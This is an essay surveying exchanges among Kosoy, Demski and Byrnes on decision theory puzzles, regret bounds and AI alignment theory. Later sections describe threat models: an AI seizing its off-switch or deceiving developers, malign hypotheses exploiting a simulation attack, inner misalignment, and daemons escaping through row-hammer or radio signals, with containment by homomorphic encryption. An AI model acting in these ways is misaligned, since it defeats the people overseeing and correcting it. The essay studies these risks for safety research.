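Kosoy regards the linear bandit results as a test on a toy model. They show that, at least in that setting, worst-case learning doesn't need an impossible amount of data. She leaves open whether such algorithms will be part of the final theory. In a rich environment, the harder question may be whether a partial description can be both simple enough to learn and detailed enough to be useful. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but not people. If its hypothesis allows people to do anything, the worst case is that somebody unplugs the robot at once, so every policy has the same worthless guarantee. A useful hypothesis has to exclude such behaviour, so the robot still needs to learn a good deal about the people it can't fully model.

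## Is it enough to solve a problem without explaining the solution?

An agent might learn to choose well in a puzzle about counterfactuals simply because it drops every hypothesis that lowers its reward. Its designers could then prove that it does well without knowing what the correct reasoning is. In the comments on his 2021 essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski discussed with Vanessa Kosoy whether that would be good enough.

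Two years earlier, Kosoy had told Demski that he was thinking about what happens inside an algorithm, while she was thinking about which desiderata it satisfies. She trusted her own approach more, because researchers can only speculate about how intelligent agents work but should be able to state what an intelligent agent is. Demski answered that he thought about desiderata too, but was less sure which notion of regret was the relevant one.

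### Troll Bridge

The puzzle at the centre of the exchange comes from Sam Eisenstat, and Demski explains it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a river by a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through the stream, which is worth 0. But if the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason", a troll blows it up with the agent on it, which is worth −10. In the simplest version, the only dumb reason is that the agent's logic, ordinary arithmetic, is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each action is worth and takes the action with the highest proven value. If it finds no such proofs, it stays off the bridge.

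Let $\varphi$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose arithmetic proves $\varphi$, and suppose the agent crosses all the same.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. It has then proved two different payoffs for something it actually does, so its arithmetic is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
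4. So a proof of $\varphi$ would make $\varphi$ true, and arithmetic can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, which turns such self-fulfilling proofs into real ones, arithmetic proves $\varphi$. The agent takes the stream.

If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the troll would never have blown up the bridge. Demski doesn't blame the agent for not crossing, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own arithmetic is consistent. He objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode. The agent also reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

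An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. If it thinks an explosion has probability $p$, crossing is worth

$$10(1-p)-10p=10-20p$$

on average, which beats the stream whenever $p$ is below one half. But Demski shows that this agent also refuses if it *respects logic*, meaning that it gives probability one to whatever it can prove and zero to whatever it can refute. The agent follows the *chicken rule*: if it is ever certain that it won't take an action, it takes that action. Designers add this rule to block the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that can't be certain of its own choice can't write off the alternative as impossible.

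If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, the troll now counts that as dumb. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives a utility of −10. It then prefers the stream, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and if it did, the troll would blow up the bridge. Once again, a proof that crossing is bad would make crossing bad, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that crossing is bad. This proof depends on the chicken rule, which protects the agent from a different bad proof.

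The agent refuses to cross however small the penalty for an explosion is. If an explosion took away only a millionth of a point, crossing would be worthwhile unless the agent was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. But the agent is completely sure, because of a proof that works only because the agent would act on it. Experience doesn't help either. According to Demski, who leaves out the details, an agent that uses logical induction may cross successfully for a long time, then find the proof and stop.

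One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that needs proofs would cross only if it had proved itself consistent, and a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so it should not cross. Demski had compared the agent to a chess player who could sacrifice his queen to force checkmate in four moves, but who doesn't because he reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the rest. Demski conceded that it can make sense to expect bad moves after a bad-looking one, but not when the move looks bad only because the player expects to bungle what follows, and he expects that only because the move looks bad. Demski eventually based his argument on the agent that weighs risks, since that agent had no independent reason to think crossing was a bad idea.

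He doesn't expect trolls like this to matter much in practice. He uses outlandish cases because it is hard to work out what a theory of counterfactuals recommends in complicated real ones.

### Demski's way across

Evidential decision theory fails at Troll Bridge because it treats an action as evidence. The agent adds "I cross" to what it knows and concludes, by the proof, that there will be an explosion.

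For some time, Eisenstat favoured a theory in which counterfactuals are subjective, like prior probabilities. An agent may believe almost anything about what would happen if it acted differently, as long as its belief about the action it does take matches the result. Such an agent can prove that crossing pays −10 and still think that it would get 10 if it crossed. The proof therefore no longer makes the agent refuse to cross, and the argument fails.

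However, an agent with this much freedom may never learn from its mistakes. Demski considers a small version of Newcomb's problem, repeated many times, with $1 in one box and possibly $10 in the other. Suppose the agent believes its choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes. It takes one box, gets $10, and concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It never sees what the other choice would have paid on that occasion, so nothing corrects the belief. Demski also argues that a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action ("if I did this") differs from its conditional expectation ("given that I do this"). Eisenstat came to agree with him.

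Demski's solution is that the two expectations should agree in every real situation without being equal by definition. Suppose an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10. If it had a proof that crossing yields −10, its conditional expectation would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. It acts on the counterfactual one, so it would cross for a good reason and the troll would let it pass. Since a proof that crossing is bad would no longer make crossing bad, Löb's theorem wouldn't apply. The agent would therefore never find such a proof, and its two expectations would stay equal.

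On this basis, Demski called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", provided that the mathematics worked out. But he had not constructed such an agent. In his example the two expectations agree because he stipulates that they do, and the missing theory would have to explain how an agent learns to make them agree.

### A learner that gets across anyway

Infra-Bayesianism already dealt with many puzzles about prediction, but Demski worked on this partly because infra-Bayesian agents don't respect logic in the sense that Troll Bridge requires. Kosoy asked for a specific scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because of this.

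Demski had none, and said he didn't want to argue that such an agent was defective. He thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents, and others that learn from rewards, would handle cases like Troll Bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that failed there. He objected that this would give researchers no insight into the correct reasoning.

He doesn't count an ordinary learner's trouble with trolls as the same puzzle. A troll that blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses as a random experiment can prevent it from finding out that the bridge is otherwise safe. But a learner that starts out expecting crossing to go well will cross and keep collecting 10. Its success depends on its initial beliefs, whereas the logical agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs are. If the troll instead punished anyone who crossed without a record of successful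 crossings, no learner would get across, but it wouldn't be reasoning badly, since every attempt would fail.

Demski expects that a highly capable learning agent would reason logically somewhere inside, even if nothing in its learning algorithm referred to logic. The learning algorithm wouldn't explain how that agent avoids the Troll Bridge proof. He considers how it does so an important question for anyone interested in counterfactual reasoning, but says he would not claim a high probability that alignment needs the answer.

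That is a large concession, because if a learning agent gets across the bridge, Troll Bridge gives its designers no practical reason to prefer Demski's approach. But the claim is only "quite plausible", not proven, and neither Demski nor Kosoy had worked out what Troll Bridge would look like for an infra-Bayesian agent. Kosoy suggested trying an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of what is provable, and said she didn't know what would result. An agent that thinks the bridge will explode also can't learn otherwise unless it tries to cross, so it has to consider the attempt worth the risk. Because of traps, Demski prefers agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk.

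An explanation would therefore be most useful where the agent must not fail. Demski made a similar point in 2019. A good chess player who has just learned the rules of a new game can practise it in imagination, and Demski wanted a theory of how agents can get some things right on the first real attempt by reasoning about similar cases beforehand. Kosoy replied that if learning theory shows some property to be impossible, no agent can have it, however the agent works internally. She proposed Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent can run programs on a computer, as a way to capture what was right in Demski's idea. An agent with spare computing time could learn from those programs before it needed the results.

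Kosoy also gave an example of a desideratum that leads to an explanation. A regret bound is defined only in terms of reward and doesn't require the agent to predict anything. Yet the algorithms she uses to prove such bounds make predictions, since they choose among hypotheses according to how well these have predicted the past. The proof then shows why an agent that cares only about reward should predict. She wasn't convinced that logic would be useful in the same way, but said she would be very interested to be proved wrong.

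Realistic agents don't yet have such a guarantee. Demski asked whether a regret bound would hold for practical machine-learning systems, which search for a good hypothesis and find only an approximate one, rather than weighing them all. Kosoy answered that even for ordinary Bayesian agents, efficient algorithms existed only for limited hypothesis classes, such as worlds with few states. She thinks some class must be both small enough to handle and rich enough to be useful, because this is the simplest explanation for deep learning's success. But she had only speculations about what that class looks like.

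### Why care about traders who don't exist?

The two also disagreed about where a desideratum should come from. A Bayesian changes its mind only by applying Bayes' rule to something it has observed. Radical probabilism, a philosophy associated with Richard Jeffrey, keeps the laws of probability at any one moment but drops this requirement. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski notes that Jeffrey seemed uncomfortable with treating any observation as completely certain, as Bayesian updating requires. Demski's example is somebody who sleeps on a question and wakes up with a different and firmer view, but can't name anything new they learned. He thinks this change can be rational. In a talk, he said that radical probabilism contains more or less the same insight as logical induction, whose probabilities change as the reasoner thinks for longer.

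Such changes still have to obey some rules. One of them is that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to have tomorrow:

$$P_{\text{today}}(A)=\mathbb E_{\text{today}}\big[P_{\text{tomorrow}}(A)\big].$$

Suppose a mathematician thinks she is equally likely to be 20% or 60% confident in a conjecture tomorrow. She should be 40% confident today. If she sells shares in it today at 30 cents, a trader can buy them and sell them back tomorrow for 40 cents on average.

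*Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that Jeffrey's view can meet two challenges. The first is to explain how some probabilities can be better than others if they are all merely subjective. The second is to explain how a decision theory built on such probabilities can guide anyone's choices.

Kosoy thought Turing reinforcement learning could accommodate this kind of belief change. Someone who looked only at such an agent's beliefs about the physical world would see them shift for no visible reason, because the agent would be responding to "secret evidence" from the programs it had run. Demski agreed that these changes can be described as Bayesian updates with a hidden source of information, but he wanted a theory of which changes are rational that didn't require specifying the source. The logical induction criterion does this, since it allows any change of belief that no efficient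 trader can exploit.

Kosoy asked why anyone should care about being exploited by traders if such trades can't happen in the agent's environment. She holds that good beliefs matter because they help an agent act successfully, so researchers should derive their standards for belief from standards for action. Demski said this made sense to him and called it a weakness of his idea. In its defence, he noted that arguments about exploitation keep leading to properties that seem attractive for other reasons. He said a formal connection to more practical criteria would be great.

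Logical induction supports that defence, since most of its attractive properties follow from the requirement that no efficient trader can exploit it. So imagining traders is a good way to find properties that people already want in a reasoner. But a particular agent may not need all of these properties, and it could waste a lot of effort making its beliefs about irrelevant mathematics unexploitable. Kosoy's objection also weakens Demski's case for his theory of counterfactuals, because that case relies on a bookmaker the agent may never meet.

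The imaginary bettors in Appel and Kosoy's 2025 work provide the kind of formal connection Demski had hoped for, at least for the decisions the theorem covers. Appel and Kosoy use the bettors to help prove that the agent will have low regret, which answers Kosoy's question for those decisions.

### The procrastination paradox

Demski had a further reason to think Kosoy's framework was too narrow. In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent wants only that a button be pressed at some time, and doesn't mind when. It loses nothing by leaving the button for tomorrow, as long as it trusts itself to press it later. If it reasons like this every day, it never presses the button.

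The goal is simple to state but hard for a computer to evaluate, because an agent that hasn't pressed the button by a given day could still press it later. At best, a program can output "never pressed" and change its answer if the agent presses the button. The program eventually settles on the correct answer, but we can't always tell whether it has done so yet. Mathematicians call such questions *limit-computable*.

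Demski argued that an agent using logical induction would eventually press the button if it chose whichever action had the higher conditional expectation. For the agent to keep waiting, it must hold on every day $n$ that

$$P_n(\text{ever pressed}\mid\text{not today})\ \ge\ P_n(\text{ever pressed}\mid\text{today}).$$

The right-hand side approaches 1 as the agent learns that pressing the button today counts as pressing it, so the left-hand side would have to approach 1 too. But if the agent never presses the button, logical induction always leaves some probability for "never", say 2%, so the left-hand side settles near 98%. The right-hand side eventually rises above that, and the agent presses the button.

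Kosoy hadn't seen this result before and said she would be interested in a rigorous theorem. Demski had given only a sketch, and he admitted that an agent with other goals might put off pressing the button forever if it always had something better to do and felt sure it would press the button eventually. He thought this unlikely. Kosoy was also sceptical about the goal, since she leans towards views of mathematics that avoid claims about an unlimited future. The paradox doesn't arise in a model with discounted rewards, like the one she used for agents that ask an adviser for help. If a press tomorrow is worth even 1% less than a press today, an agent with nothing else to do presses the button immediately. But discounting changes the goal, because the agent in the paradox doesn't care when the button is pressed.

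Demski asked whether Kosoy was confident enough in her view to exclude such goals from the values an AI might learn from people. People could plausibly have such goals, since someone who wants humanity never to die out has a preference about an unlimited future. Kosoy replied that she finds it much harder to be confident about any detailed claim about human values than about a general theory of rationality. If the best theory allows only certain kinds of goal, she would try to describe human values within those limits. If the limits looked too tight, she would check whether the theory could be extended.

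This led them to discuss what human values are. Demski thinks people's preferences change over time, partly through irrationality and partly through legitimate reflection. In his view, a person's values can be thought of as whatever that reflection would settle on, which might be limit-computable without being computable, as in the button example. He therefore wants simple models of alignment, including Kosoy's models of learning from a human, to treat the person as a radical probabilist. Kosoy finds it fairly easy to imagine that she has a fixed utility function, except that she discounts the future inconsistently. She could also entertain the idea that philosophical deliberation about values is just a "show" people put on for strategic reasons.

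Neither offered evidence that would settle this. Demski said he wasn't sure how to resolve a difference of intuition, and Kosoy said she gives arguments about human values much less weight than abstract arguments about rational agents. Her order of work is reasonable if the theory stays open to revision. Otherwise, an AI built on the theory would have no way to represent some of the things people might turn out to want.

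### What would convince Kosoy

Kosoy said she would be convinced by a theory of rationality that had all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and also allowed a more general class of goals. As far as she knew, logical induction wasn't such a theory. Demski agreed that it wasn't, but suspected that some broader theory contains both.

Demski had an idea of how a market might combine features of logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, but he didn't know how to make it formal. In logical induction, a statement has a single price at any moment. A real market often has a spread, so a dealer might buy shares in "heads" at 30 cents and sell them at 45. This resembles an infra-Bayesian hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 30% and 45%. Demski's market would have such spreads, and its prices could also change through reflection alone. Appel and Kosoy's betting market brings the two frameworks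 closer together, but its agents still collect ordinary rewards round by round, so it doesn't allow the wider class of goals.

The influence had gone both ways before this. Kosoy said in 2019 that logical induction had helped move her from strict Bayesianism towards hypotheses that describe only part of the world, though she didn't think logic was the important part.

### Learning and keeping old promises

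In 2024, Demski took up a question much closer to Kosoy's concerns. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is about *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its prior and follows it whatever it later observes. Such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for $100 after a coin toss and would have given the agent $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. Demski supposes that Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. The updateless agent keeps paying forever. Many people would start to feel foolish after a hundred weeks, and more so if the deal depended on a digit of $\pi$ instead of a coin.

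The problem gets worse if the agent starts with a broad prior, which it needs to learn about an unfamiliar world. Suppose it initially assigns a 50% chance to living in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. It may then refuse on Earth because of the lizards' reward, even after it learns that it lives on Earth and will never meet them. A commenter objected that other imaginary creatures might reward the opposite policy and cancel this out. Demski admitted he had overstated the problem, but doubted that all such rewards would cancel.

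He described a condition called *Eventual Learning*. Let $P_t$ be the agent's beliefs after it has fully updated on everything observed by time $t$. At time $t$ the agent follows UDT with the prior

$$P_{f(t)},\qquad f(t)\to\infty,$$

where $f$ may grow much more slowly than $t$. The agent keeps faith with its older beliefs for a while, so it can still benefit from some deals like Omega's, but in the end it accepts every fact. It therefore stops paying for the old coin toss at some point. Demski doesn't necessarily endorse this as a rule of rationality. He uses it to show that when people say UDT solves a problem, they are assuming that the agent has somehow learned which problem it faces. Kosoy had made a similar complaint years before, that decision theorists take a model of the world for granted and don't ask how an agent could learn it.

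Demski also sketched a compromise that treats the two possible outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. If the agent pays $k$ times, it ends up with $500-100k$ dollars in one case and $500+10{,}000k$ in the other. A standard bargaining rule maximizes the product of these two amounts. The product is 6.15 million for two payments and 6.1 million for three, so the agent pays only twice.

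In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one commenter argued that there can be no general solution, because an agent has to choose for each fact whether to update on it. Demski replied that an agent facing the same choice repeatedly can still do some of each. His essay also noted that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would choose to stay updateless if it could modify itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch first results, for several versions of UDT, on when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this question used agents that must prove things about their actions, and it ran into Löb's theorem. The new results concern agents that maximize expected utility. Much like Kosoy, Demski and his coauthors state a property and look for conditions under which an agent has it, but their property is stability rather than low regret.

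Kosoy joined the discussion in December 2025 and agreed that no agent can both learn and remain perfectly faithful to its prior. She compared the difficulty to that of traps, which a prudent agent can avoid only by relying on its prior, so it will miss some opportunities. She thinks an agent should stick to its prior about physics but learn about logic. Taken at face value, this means it should keep paying when a coin decided the outcome and eventually stop when a digit of $\pi$ decided it, whereas Demski's condition makes it stop in both cases. Kosoy believes that a no-regret criterion in a framework she calls Formal Computational Realism implies something like Eventual Learning, but she has not yet proved it.

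## Can a performance guarantee leave out the hardest part of alignment?

Proofs of regret bounds look like ordinary learning theory and contain nothing about an AI that seizes its off-switch or deceives its developers. Kosoy still expects a strong enough bound, with the right objective, to rule out both. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes (2021) suspects that this approach hides the hard part of alignment, though he rated his confidence as low. Kosoy replied in notes inside the article and in the comments.

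### How a bound could protect the off-switch

Suppose the best policy scores 100, and any run in which the AI seizes its off-switch scores at most 50. An AI that seizes the switch with probability $p$ then scores at most $100-50p$ on average, so its regret is at least $50p$. More generally, if seizing the switch costs at least $L$ points and a theorem limits regret to $R$,

$$pL\le\text{regret}\le R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{R}{L}.$$

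If $R$ is 1 and $L$ is 50, the probability that the AI seizes the switch is at most 2%. The same bound applies to deception and any other behavior the objective penalizes as heavily, including tricks nobody has thought of.

Byrnes can't point to a flaw in this kind of argument, but it seems too easy to him. Whenever he thinks about a design that might be capable enough to be dangerous, such as a deep neural network, he concludes that proving it would let people switch it off would be very hard. Kosoy replies with her comparison to cryptography. A security proof covers every possible attack within the model's assumptions, so cryptographers don't need to list the attacks, but finding such a proof takes a lot of work. She adds that she does think about the familiar failures, and asks how a proposal would deal with one of them to check that she hasn't accidentally assumed the problem away.

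For the formula to help, the objective has to make $L$ large for everything that matters, and somebody has to prove a small $R$ for an AI that is capable enough to be useful. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, points out that even a very low error rate may not be safe, because an AI could save its one error for a critical moment. A regret bound deals with this only if $L$ reflects the damage and $R$ is tiny compared with $L$. To guarantee that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in a million, $R$ has to be less than a millionth of $L$. Byrnes mainly doubts that anyone can prove such a bound without discussing the failures themselves.

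### When the agent's concepts change

His main example is an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent learns a better model of the world and its goal no longer fits. For example, a hospital AI might have to keep patients alive and count a patient as alive if the heart is beating. Later it learns about brain death, and about operations in which surgeons stop the heart on purpose. Its goal treated having a beating heart and being alive as the same thing, but its new model has a separate concept for each.

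Suppose the AI keeps maximizing heartbeats, and this is a mistake in 2% of cases, with each mistake losing one point. After $T$ cases, its regret is at least $0.02T$. A useful regret bound must grow more slowly than $T$, so this AI cannot satisfy one.

Byrnes generalizes from cases like this. Suppose that AIs of some advanced kind get through ontological crises only if they have a special feature for carrying their goals over to new concepts. A regret bound for all AIs of that kind would be false, because AIs without the feature would be counterexamples. A true theorem would have to assume the feature, and its proof would have to show why it works, which means discussing ontological crises. He expects the same to hold for the other failures that worry alignment researchers.

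The logic is sound, but it shows only that a proof must use some property that the failing AIs lack, and that property can be far more general than the failure. Kosoy gave an example in 2018, based on an attack that Paul Christiano had described. A hostile superintelligence runs many simulations of an AI in a world that looks like ours. At a crucial moment, the simulations diverge from Earth in a way that rewards a harmful action. If the AI thinks it is probably in a simulation, it may take the harmful action on Earth too. But an AI that uses delegative reinforcement learning asks its human adviser what to do when its hypotheses disagree about which actions the adviser might take. It would therefore ask at the crucial moment, see the adviser behave like someone on Earth, and reject the simulation hypothesis. The proof for such agents doesn't mention simulations. Kosoy acknowledged that the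 attack might still succeed if the AI's prior made the simulation overwhelmingly more likely than Earth.

Ontological crises fit Byrnes's prediction better. Kosoy told him that she dislikes the name because it assumes a particular way of looking at the problem, but she agreed that a theory must cover agents that care about things they can't observe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains why the usual bounds don't cover them. If we take the obvious shortcut and replace the agent's real goal with its expected value given what the agent observes, the agent can have zero regret and still do worse at its real goal than it could have. Suppose an agent wants to prevent malaria and thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two worlds that it can't tell apart. Programme A prevents 100 cases in world 1 and none in world 2, while programme B prevents 40 in both. The shortcut scores A at 50 and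 B at 40 in either world, so an agent that always chooses A has zero regret. But if it is in world 2, it prevents 40 fewer cases each time than it could have and never finds out.

Kosoy therefore wants bounds stated in terms of the hidden quantity itself. These are harder to get, because even in a world without traps the agent may be unable to learn what it needs. She discusses this failure explicitly, as Byrnes said a proof would have to, and treats it as a reason to change the desideratum.

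### A second optimizer inside the AI

Byrnes emphasizes *inner alignment* most. An AI is *outer aligned* if doing well on its objective means doing what people want. It is inner aligned if any goal-directed planning inside it is aimed at that objective. Soares's worry that AI training could repeat what happened with evolution and birth control is about inner alignment.

Inner misalignment can arise in two ways. In one, developers train a large network by gradient descent, and a planner with its own goal (a *mesa-optimizer*) forms inside it. In the other, programmers write the planner themselves, but its goals have to refer to concepts in a world model that the AI learned from data. Byrnes calls this kind of system a *steered optimizer*. Nobody has labelled the concepts, so the programmers may attach a goal to the wrong one.

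Byrnes uses Kosoy's Hippocratic timeline-driven learning as his example. In this design, an AI picks among things its user might have done. It only has to predict what the user will do next and how the user will later rate the chance of success. Byrnes accepts that if both predictions are accurate enough, the AI is safe, apart from any harm it does outside its intended outputs. He calls the design an especially good kind of outer alignment because its safety doesn't require perfect predictions. But he asks whether something inside the predictor might be pursuing another goal.

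He thinks this cannot happen in a simple Bayesian learner. The learner has a list of hypotheses and updates the probability of each after every observation, so nothing in it is trying to do anything. Kosoy disagreed with this concession. In her framework, inner misalignment appears as a *malign hypothesis*. A hypothesis can describe a world that contains a scheming agent, as Christiano's simulation does, and such a hypothesis might predict perfectly until a wrong prediction would do the most damage.

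She referred Byrnes to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which Michael Cohen had posted earlier in 2021. Cohen and his coauthors describe a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. They prove a limit on how likely the learner can make an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The learner asks for help less and less often over time. The proof assumes that the learner's hypotheses include a correct model of the demonstrator.

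How often would it have to ask? In the comments, Kosoy sketched an answer for a simplified case with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and all malign hypotheses together weigh at most $\epsilon$. The AI gives an answer if the hypotheses behind it outweigh the others by more than $\epsilon$, since malign hypotheses can't then have tipped the balance, or if all remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks. At first the two sides are almost equal whenever it asks, so each reply eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight has fallen to about $\epsilon$, at most $\epsilon/\delta$ hypotheses are left, and each question eliminates at least one. The total is roughly

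$$\log_2\frac1\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon}{\delta}.$$

If malign hypotheses have a weight of 1% and the truth has a weight of one in a million, the AI needs about 7 questions and then up to 10,000 more. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions in the simplified case, but he thought there was a significant probability that $\epsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, which would mean more questions than any human could answer. He also noted that a practical system would probably run one good hypothesis most of the time, as a neural network seems to, and that comparing many hypotheses could take vastly more computation.

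Much of the problem therefore depends on the prior. No one has proved that malign hypotheses are complicated enough for a preference for simple ones to give them little weight, and Demski regards the lack of a proof as the core of the inner alignment problem. A hypothesis that predicts a world full of people already has to describe goals and planning, so a scheming agent might add very little to its length. A short piece of code might even be enough to make any harmless hypothesis treacherous. Penalizing slow programs doesn't clearly help either, because even if treachery requires a long calculation, an AI that runs a city's traffic for years could do a little of it each day.

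In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy again responds with a desideratum, that the AI approximately maximize the user's utility function as judged by the user's own beliefs. By this definition, an AI with the right goal is still misaligned if its starting beliefs differ too much from the user's, because it may then come to trust a hypothesis the user would have rejected. She conjectures that agents built on infra-Bayesian physicalism would avoid the simulation attack, because two such agents in the same universe would reach similar beliefs from similar priors and evidence. The conjecture is informal, and even if it is true, people would be protected only if the theory also describes the user well enough.

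### Does learning good concepts require goals?

Byrnes thinks a simple Bayesian learner would be safe but would never become capable enough. The Hippocratic AI has to predict the results of the user's actions better than the user can. Suppose the user is writing an article about alignment and is about to type a new idea. To judge whether the idea will help, the AI must already have thought of it and worked out its consequences. A simple Bayesian learner only reweights a list of hypotheses, so it can't do this unless someone puts the right ideas on the list.

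Byrnes compares inventing concepts to playing a video game. A thinker can look for an analogy or ask whether a pattern generalizes, and each move affects which moves come next. Early hints can suggest whether a line of thought is worthwhile, but the thinker only finds out in hindsight. He argues that the only reliable way to get good at this is to try many things and learn which ones work. He calls this "RL-on-thoughts", meaning reinforcement learning that rewards the AI's own thoughts.

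For example, an AI that helps someone design microscopes might notice that lenses have something to do with symplectic transformations, a topic in geometry. It would need to make understanding them a temporary goal, and perhaps reread a linear algebra textbook because it expected this to help. It would also learn which of its habits of thought work best. Byrnes thinks RL-on-thoughts is necessary but also dangerous. An AI can't carry out its plans to understand something if somebody switches it off, so he concludes that it would, by default, look for a way to control its off-switch.

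Kosoy agreed that an AI needs to learn which thoughts are worth having, but said that this didn't invalidate her approach. Turing reinforcement learning, in which running a program is an action, was her attempt to formalize this kind of learning. In her 2023 article, she calls agents that can do this *metacognitive* and describes a danger close to the one Byrnes has in mind. If the agent is certain that running a program never has side effects, it might simulate a malign agent that then escapes from the simulation. Kosoy suggests that randomizing the exact code the agent runs might help. In a later comment, she wrote that metacognitive agents had yet to be analyzed in depth, so her theory currently includes the process that Byrnes fears but no guarantee that covers it.

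Her designs for learning from people don't fill this gap. They limit the AI to outputs a person might have produced, but they don't limit how the AI learns about the world. Byrnes thinks it may be possible to build an AI that learns about the world the way people do, though he says this would be a very different research programme.

He ends by attributing his disagreement with Kosoy to the particular class of algorithms she has in mind, roughly Bayesian updating over a list of hypotheses and more elaborate versions of it. He rejects two other explanations. He would also like to prove theorems, and he doesn't think it matters much whether researchers start from algorithms or from desiderata, because someone who starts from an algorithm and proves that it has a good property can call the property a desideratum afterwards. Kosoy replied that she had a particular class of desiderata in mind.

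In the comments she made a stronger claim: any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior. Let $\zeta(\mu)$ be the prior weight of environment $\mu$, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\bar V$ the discounted average reward per step. If the algorithm follows policy $\pi_\gamma$, then

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\sum_\mu\zeta(\mu)\Big(\max_{\pi}\bar V^{\pi}_\mu-\bar V^{\pi_\gamma}_\mu\Big)=0.$$

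The average loss per step goes to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Kosoy thinks this also holds for deep reinforcement learning, though nobody yet knows the right prior or how quickly the loss shrinks. As a starting point, she cited work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues on what three-layer networks can learn from a fixed set of data. If she is right, Byrnes's distinction between classes of algorithms matters much less, because the same kind of theorem would apply to brains, neural networks and explicit Bayesian agents.

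The prior has to be "natural" because any policy has zero regret relative to a prior that puts all its weight on a world where that policy is the best one. The prior also determines how much protection the bound gives. If the weighted sum is at most $R$, the regret in the true environment $\mu$ is at most $R/\zeta(\mu)$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $R=0.001$. If the true environment has a weight of 1%, the AI loses at most 0.1 points per step. If its weight is below 0.1%, the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. Byrnes expects that building a really good prior, with useful concepts that no human has thought of, is almost as hard as the whole safety problem.

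In the comments, Kosoy confirmed that she deliberately simplifies and relaxes her assumptions later, as she did with her assumptions about human advisers, provided that the simplified problem keeps some core difficulty. Byrnes objects that assuming a good prior removes the core difficulty. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists finding a suitable prior among its main problems, so Kosoy is aware of the question and has postponed it. Postponing it is reasonable if the theorems proved in the meantime will still apply to whatever process eventually builds the prior.

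### Harm that bypasses the output channel

Regret depends only on what the AI sends through its intended output, such as text on a screen. But computation is also a physical process. An AI might exploit a bug in its operating system to send messages over the internet, or use its memory chips to transmit radio signals. Demski mentions "row-hammer" attacks, in which a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that it changes neighbouring cells it has no permission to alter. Kosoy uses the name *non-Cartesian daemons* for malign agents inside an AI's computation that act in these ways.

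In 2018 she proposed blocking them with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In a toy version, Ann wants a stranger to add 17 and 25 without learning either number. She adds a secret 500 to each, the stranger adds 517 and 525 to get 1,042, and Ann subtracts 1,000 to get 42. Real schemes can do this for any computation, including a whole AI. A daemon inside the encrypted AI couldn't control what its calculations look like from outside, so it couldn't turn them into a radio signal of its choice or an attack on the hardware. Only the holder of the key could read the AI's intended output.

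This requires encryption that even quantum computers can't break, and a daemon that can't reach any physical process with more computing power than a quantum computer. Engineers would probably have to generate the key from quantum randomness and keep it far from the AI's hardware.

The main drawback is that homomorphic encryption makes computation extremely slow. Kosoy worried that the protected AI would fall behind unprotected rivals. She thought the slowdown might be acceptable if developers had a great deal of spare hardware, or if a national or international project had orders of magnitude more computing power than its competitors. Otherwise, engineers could try to verify formally that the AI can't break its own software and that almost no information leaks out. They would then need an argument that the aligned AI would defeat a daemon that could exploit only this small leak, and Kosoy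 didn't know what that argument would look like.

A performance guarantee leaves out one kind of harm, which Kosoy handles separately with assumptions about physics and engineering. Byrnes had nothing to add to her treatment and considers the intended output channel the harder part of the problem.

### New concepts or new desiderata?

Most of Byrnes's argument doesn't particularly support working on concepts first. If a bound doesn't cover agents with hidden goals, or treats a malign hypothesis as acceptable, theorists can look for a better bound. Demski's proposals for a formal theory of inner alignment also start from properties that theorists could try to guarantee. One is accuracy in new situations. A strong enough guarantee of this would rule out an AI that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Another proposal gives more weight to errors at important moments.

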